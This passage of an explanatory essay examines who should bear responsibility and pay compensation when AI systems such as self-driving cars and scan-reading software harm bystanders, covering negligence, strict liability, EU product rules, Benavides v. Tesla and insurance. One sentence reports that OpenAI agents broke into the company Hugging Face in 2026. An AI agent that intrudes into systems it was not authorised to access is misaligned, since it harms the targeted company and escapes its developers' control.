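Porter imagines a woman called Jacinta whose self-driving car is taking her to the supermarket. Striped shadows from a row of trees make the car slow to detect a child who runs into the road. It asks Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and the car hits the child. Even if Jacinta and the engineers were careful, they may still be to blame by Porter's standard, because convenience and a liking for new technology are weak reasons to put a child at risk. People who send a robot to clear a minefield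 have a much better reason for taking a risk. If the robot hurts someone despite proper care, Porter holds them responsible but does not blame them.

The third condition seems too demanding. Driving yourself to the supermarket also endangers children, yet we do not normally blame a careful driver for an unavoidable accident. If Jacinta's car drives more safely than she does, it would be odd to blame her for using it but not for driving herself. Porter replies in part that being hurt by a machine, with no person in control, is a different kind of harm. That may matter to the child's family, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh a lower chance of injury. The idea that responsibility follows delegation is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on the third condition.

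Luck raises another difficulty, because thousands of people might make the same decision as Jacinta and only one of their cars might hit a child. Porter borrows an answer from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who holds that the unlucky person is to blame for more things than the others but is not more to blame.

### Risks that other people control

These theories start with the people who made the decision. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), researchers at Australia's national science agency, start instead with the relationship between those people and the ones they endanger. Every risk involves somebody who decides to take it, somebody who benefits and somebody exposed to it. One person can have all three roles, as a lone mountaineer does. With a driverless taxi, the company makes the decisions and collects the fares, passengers share the benefit and the danger, and pedestrians who never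 use the service face the danger without benefiting.

Passengers and pedestrians both depend on the company's choices, but passengers chose to ride. Pedestrians' only way to stop the company from operating on their street is to campaign for a ban. Douglas and colleagues draw on the philosophers Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm, who use the term "domination" for power over another party that no effective rule limits. On this view, the company can wrong pedestrians even if it never injures one. Traffic law partly limits the company's power, and duties to reduce the risk and account for accidents can limit it further.

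That may overstate how unusual the position of pedestrians is, since they have no say over who gets a driving licence either. But human drivers have to pass a public test and obey rules that everyone knows, while a company can change how its whole fleet drives with one software update that pedestrians would not know about and could not judge.

If a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, Douglas and colleagues would blame the developer only if it could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances and had an effective way to reduce the risk but didn't use it. They also hold that the developer has a moral duty to compensate the pedestrian only if it is to blame. If nobody could have foreseen the error, the developer would owe the pedestrian an explanation but no money. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that the developer would still owe compensation, which seems fairer because it chose the risk and earned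 money from it, while the pedestrian did neither.

### A system worth 80 that does 100 of harm

There is also an economic reason to make the company pay. Economists call the harm a transaction does to outsiders a negative externality. Suppose a system is worth 80 to the company that owns it and causes expected harm of 100 to strangers. Using it makes society worse off by 20, but the company still gains 80 if it pays nothing for the harm, so it will use the system. If it had to pay the full 100, it would lose 20 by using the system and so would leave it switched off.

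Making the owner pay can also lead to a safer system. Suppose a monitor costs 15 and reduces the expected harm from 100 to 30. An owner who does not pay for harm has no financial reason to buy the monitor, which would reduce the gain from 80 to 65. An owner who pays for all of the harm would gain 35 (80 − 15 − 30) by using the system with the monitor, but lose 20 without it. That owner has a reason to buy the monitor and to look for other ways of reducing the harm that a court might never think of.

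This works only if victims can trace the harm to the system. If they can trace only a tenth of it, the owner expects to pay 10 and keep 70 without the monitor, or pay 3 and keep 62 with it, so the monitor isn't worth buying. Missed diagnoses could easily fit this pattern. One remedy would be to multiply the damages by ten in the cases that come to light. This is an economic argument for punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation.

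### Why negligence fits badly

In most legal systems, someone injured by a stranger normally has to prove negligence. The victim must show that the other party failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused the injury. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. Skipping a precaution is careless if

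cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose extra testing costs $50,000 and would prevent an accident that would cost $10 million. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100,000, so a developer who skips the testing is careless. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10,000, and skipping it is reasonable. For a blind spot that nobody has found, there is no good estimate of the probability to use in this comparison.

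*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, applies this problem to people who use AI. A doctor often cannot predict when a program will be wrong or recognise the error when it happens, so it is hard for a court to say what a careful doctor would have done differently.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. A driverless car hitting a pedestrian is easy to foresee, but hardly anyone could have predicted that the car would keep changing its label for a woman with a bicycle and discard her earlier positions each time. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which helps the victim. But the victim must still identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. The evidence for that is in the company's test results, logs and code, and the victim would need a lawyer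 and expert witnesses to obtain and interpret it.

### What strict liability changes

Under strict liability, a company has to pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The table applies each rule to the system worth 80, with the optional monitor that costs 15.

| Rule | Owner's gain without the monitor | Owner's gain with the monitor | Owner buys it? | Harm strangers bear themselves |
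|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 80 | 65 | No | 100 |
| Negligence, if a court would blame the owner for not having a monitor | −20 | 65 | Yes | 30 |
| Negligence, if a court would call the harm unforeseeable | 80 | 65 | No | 100 |
| Strict liability | −20 | 35 | Yes | 0 |

If courts treat harms from blind spots as unforeseeable, negligence law gives the owner the same incentives as no liability. Even when negligence law works well, strangers bear a loss of 30, because a careful owner owes them nothing.

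American courts developed strict liability for manufacturers in the 1960s, mainly to protect buyers. In *Elmore*, the 1969 case about the loose drive shaft, the California Supreme Court extended it to bystanders, reasoning that they deserve at least as much protection as buyers.

Under strict product liability, the victim still has to prove that the product had a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design, such as a badly fitted bolt, and is fairly easy to recognise. A blind spot is normally in every copy of the software, so a court would probably treat it as a design defect. Courts in many American states then ask whether the manufacturer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design. The victim therefore faces much of the same difficulty as in a negligence claim, and would have to show that a different network or safeguard would have prevented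 the injury.

### The European rules

The EU has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new law, Directive 2024/2853, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Anyone injured can claim, including a bystander who never bought or used the product. A scan-reading program that a hospital bought in 2025 remains under the old rules unless its supplier later modifies it substantially.

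Victims still have to prove a defect, but the directive makes this easier. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can take into account the product's ability to keep learning after sale. If a victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

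The directive also covers only some kinds of loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The directive also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses the property only for professional purposes. It excludes the loss or corruption of data used for any professional purpose. A company therefore cannot claim under the directive if an agent breaks into its servers and corrupts its business records. Neither can a man who spends two days in jail after a false face match, unless he suffers a medically recognised injury.

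Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot rewrite that law.

The most important provision for blind spots may be the development-risk defence. A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The period covered includes the time after sale when the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through updates. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, on a similar defence in the 1985 rules, that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. A developer therefore cannot rely on its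 own ignorance or its competitors'. If a published search method would have exposed the blind spot, the defence should fail.

Liability is hardest to assign when no existing method could have found the blind spot. If developers have a defence whenever nobody could have discovered the particular fault, the victim bears the loss. But the defence would protect almost no developers if it could be defeated by showing that everyone knew such networks have hidden faults.

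A German case on the older rules offers some support for the second reading. In 1995, the Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a company whose reused mineral-water bottle had burst because of a hairline crack. Bottlers knew such cracks occurred, and it did not matter that the company could not detect this one. However, judges may not accept the comparison, because the crack was in a single bottle, while a blind spot affects every copy of a program. Countries can also keep national rules that deny manufacturers the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 law.

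In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who still had to prove fault. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. This could have helped people whose losses the product rules don't cover, such as a wrongly arrested suspect. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

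In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive plans for an AI liability law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members wanted a new law, while the centre-right opposed more regulation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody praises an exploding phone charger as innovation, and that its maker has to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the AI Act is no substitute for a liability law, because it mainly sets out what companies must do before and after they release a system and does not give an injured person a right to compensation.

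Van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing and development too. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over who should answer for harm that AI agents cause before their commercial release. The product directive leaves a gap here, because a company testing its own model has not yet put it on the market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. According to Stanciuc, Altman raised the idea after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

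### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict for bystanders came in August 2025, in a case about Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

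Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. They brought strict liability claims for defective design, failure to warn and defective manufacture, and a fourth claim for negligent misrepresentation (order, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025).

The judge dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims before trial. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a defence-side law firm, explains that a misrepresentation claim requires a duty of care between the parties, and that Tesla owed the couple none. Bystanders therefore need a separate route to compensation. A buyer could complain of having relied on an exaggerated description of Autopilot, but the couple were standing by the road and had not relied on anything Tesla said.

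The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages to share. The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33 percent share of a total loss of about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the estate and Angulo.

The case has little bearing on blind spots in the strict sense. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, but it neither warned McGee nor braked. Marquette University Law School explains that the main arguments for a design defect were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to make sure they paid attention. Both problems were foreseeable. The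 verdict shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer partly liable to bystanders even when the driver was plainly careless, but it leaves open what would happen if a network failed to detect a person for a reason nobody understood.

Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the car had no defect, that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that the company had no duty to warn. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber has asked the appeals court to throw out the award, arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. That argument has some merit if other carmakers had good reasons to leave the features out. But if common practice were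 always a defence, a whole industry could avoid liability by neglecting the same precaution.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. Electrek reports that they want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would reduce the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million, and Tesla's total bill from $243 million to about $170 million.

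The original total was 5.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation. Under the economic argument for punitive damages, that would be about right if Tesla paid for only one in every six comparable harms. A fatal crash is much harder to overlook than a missed diagnosis, which weakens the argument here, but victims can struggle to prove what the software did. Marquette University Law School notes suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. Punitive damages are also meant to punish, so the economic calculation is not the only test.

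### When the company cannot pay

A right to compensation is worth little if the company cannot pay. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 10,000, so the expected harm is again 100. If the company has only 500, the most it expects to lose is 1 percent of 500, or 5. Using a system worth 80 to the company is still profitable, even under strict liability, and the victims of a disaster would recover only a twentieth of their loss.

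Compulsory insurance can solve both problems. An insurer that has to cover the full loss would charge at least 100 for the policy, which makes the system unprofitable unless the owner reduces the risk. The insurer also has the money to pay victims. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 takes this approach. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to prove that anybody was careless or that the software had a defect. This is close to what Rathkopf and Heinrichs want, which is compensation that does not depend on finding a culprit.

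Insurers are wary of AI because its failures can be correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million and will almost never need more than $25 million. If every hospital uses the same program and one blind spot would cause all the claims at once, the expected payout is still $10 million, but there is a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion bill, which would bankrupt an insurer with only $25 million in reserve.

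Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, a company that writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These apply to software that produces text, images or other content, so they matter more for language models than for a program that only classifies scans. A company whose policy has such an exclusion is still liable for the harm but has to pay from its own funds, which may be enough for Tesla but not for a small supplier of medical software. If the company can find an insurer willing to sell it separate cover, it will at least learn how that insurer prices the risk.

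### Could strict liability cost lives?

The main objection to strict liability is that it may keep people from using systems that save more lives than they take. The attorneys general in the Tesla case argue similarly that excessive punitive damages deter innovation. A company earns nothing from the pedestrians its cars avoid hitting, so if it has to pay for everyone they do hit, it may give up on a system that makes the streets safer.

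The problem is greatest when the law treats machines more strictly than people. Suppose human taxi drivers cause 300 of harm to strangers, but courts find them negligent for only a quarter of it, so the taxi company pays 75. Driverless taxis would cause 100 of harm, but strict liability would make the company pay for all of it. If other costs are equal, the company saves 25 by employing human drivers, and strangers suffer an extra 200 of harm. Applying strict liability to human drivers too would remove this distortion, because the company would then pay 300 for the harm they cause. Judging both by the same negligence standard would also remove it, but victims of blind spots would then often go without compensation.

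The objection seems weak for robotaxis at present. In the insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower than for human drivers. If the average claim costs the same, a stricter rule would have to multiply Waymo's liability more than twelvefold to push it above that of human drivers. Waymo took part in the study, but even with a much smaller advantage, a stricter rule could apply without raising the company's liability above that level. A stricter rule would more easily deter companies from deploying a less profitable system that mainly benefits strangers.

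Vaccines offer a precedent for compensating victims without driving a useful product off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits led several manufacturers to leave the American market, and Congress responded in 1986 by creating a national compensation programme. A tax on each dose now funds the programme, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. People with a recognised injury can receive money without proving that the manufacturer was negligent or that the vaccine was defective.

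A similar fund for AI could collect a small charge for each scan or mile. If every developer paid the same rate, a careful one would gain nothing from causing less harm, so the rate would have to rise with the injuries recorded for each system. Those records would be fairly complete for cars but much less so for hospitals, because a patient who does not know that software missed a collapsed lung will not apply to the fund, and the injury will not raise the developer's rate.
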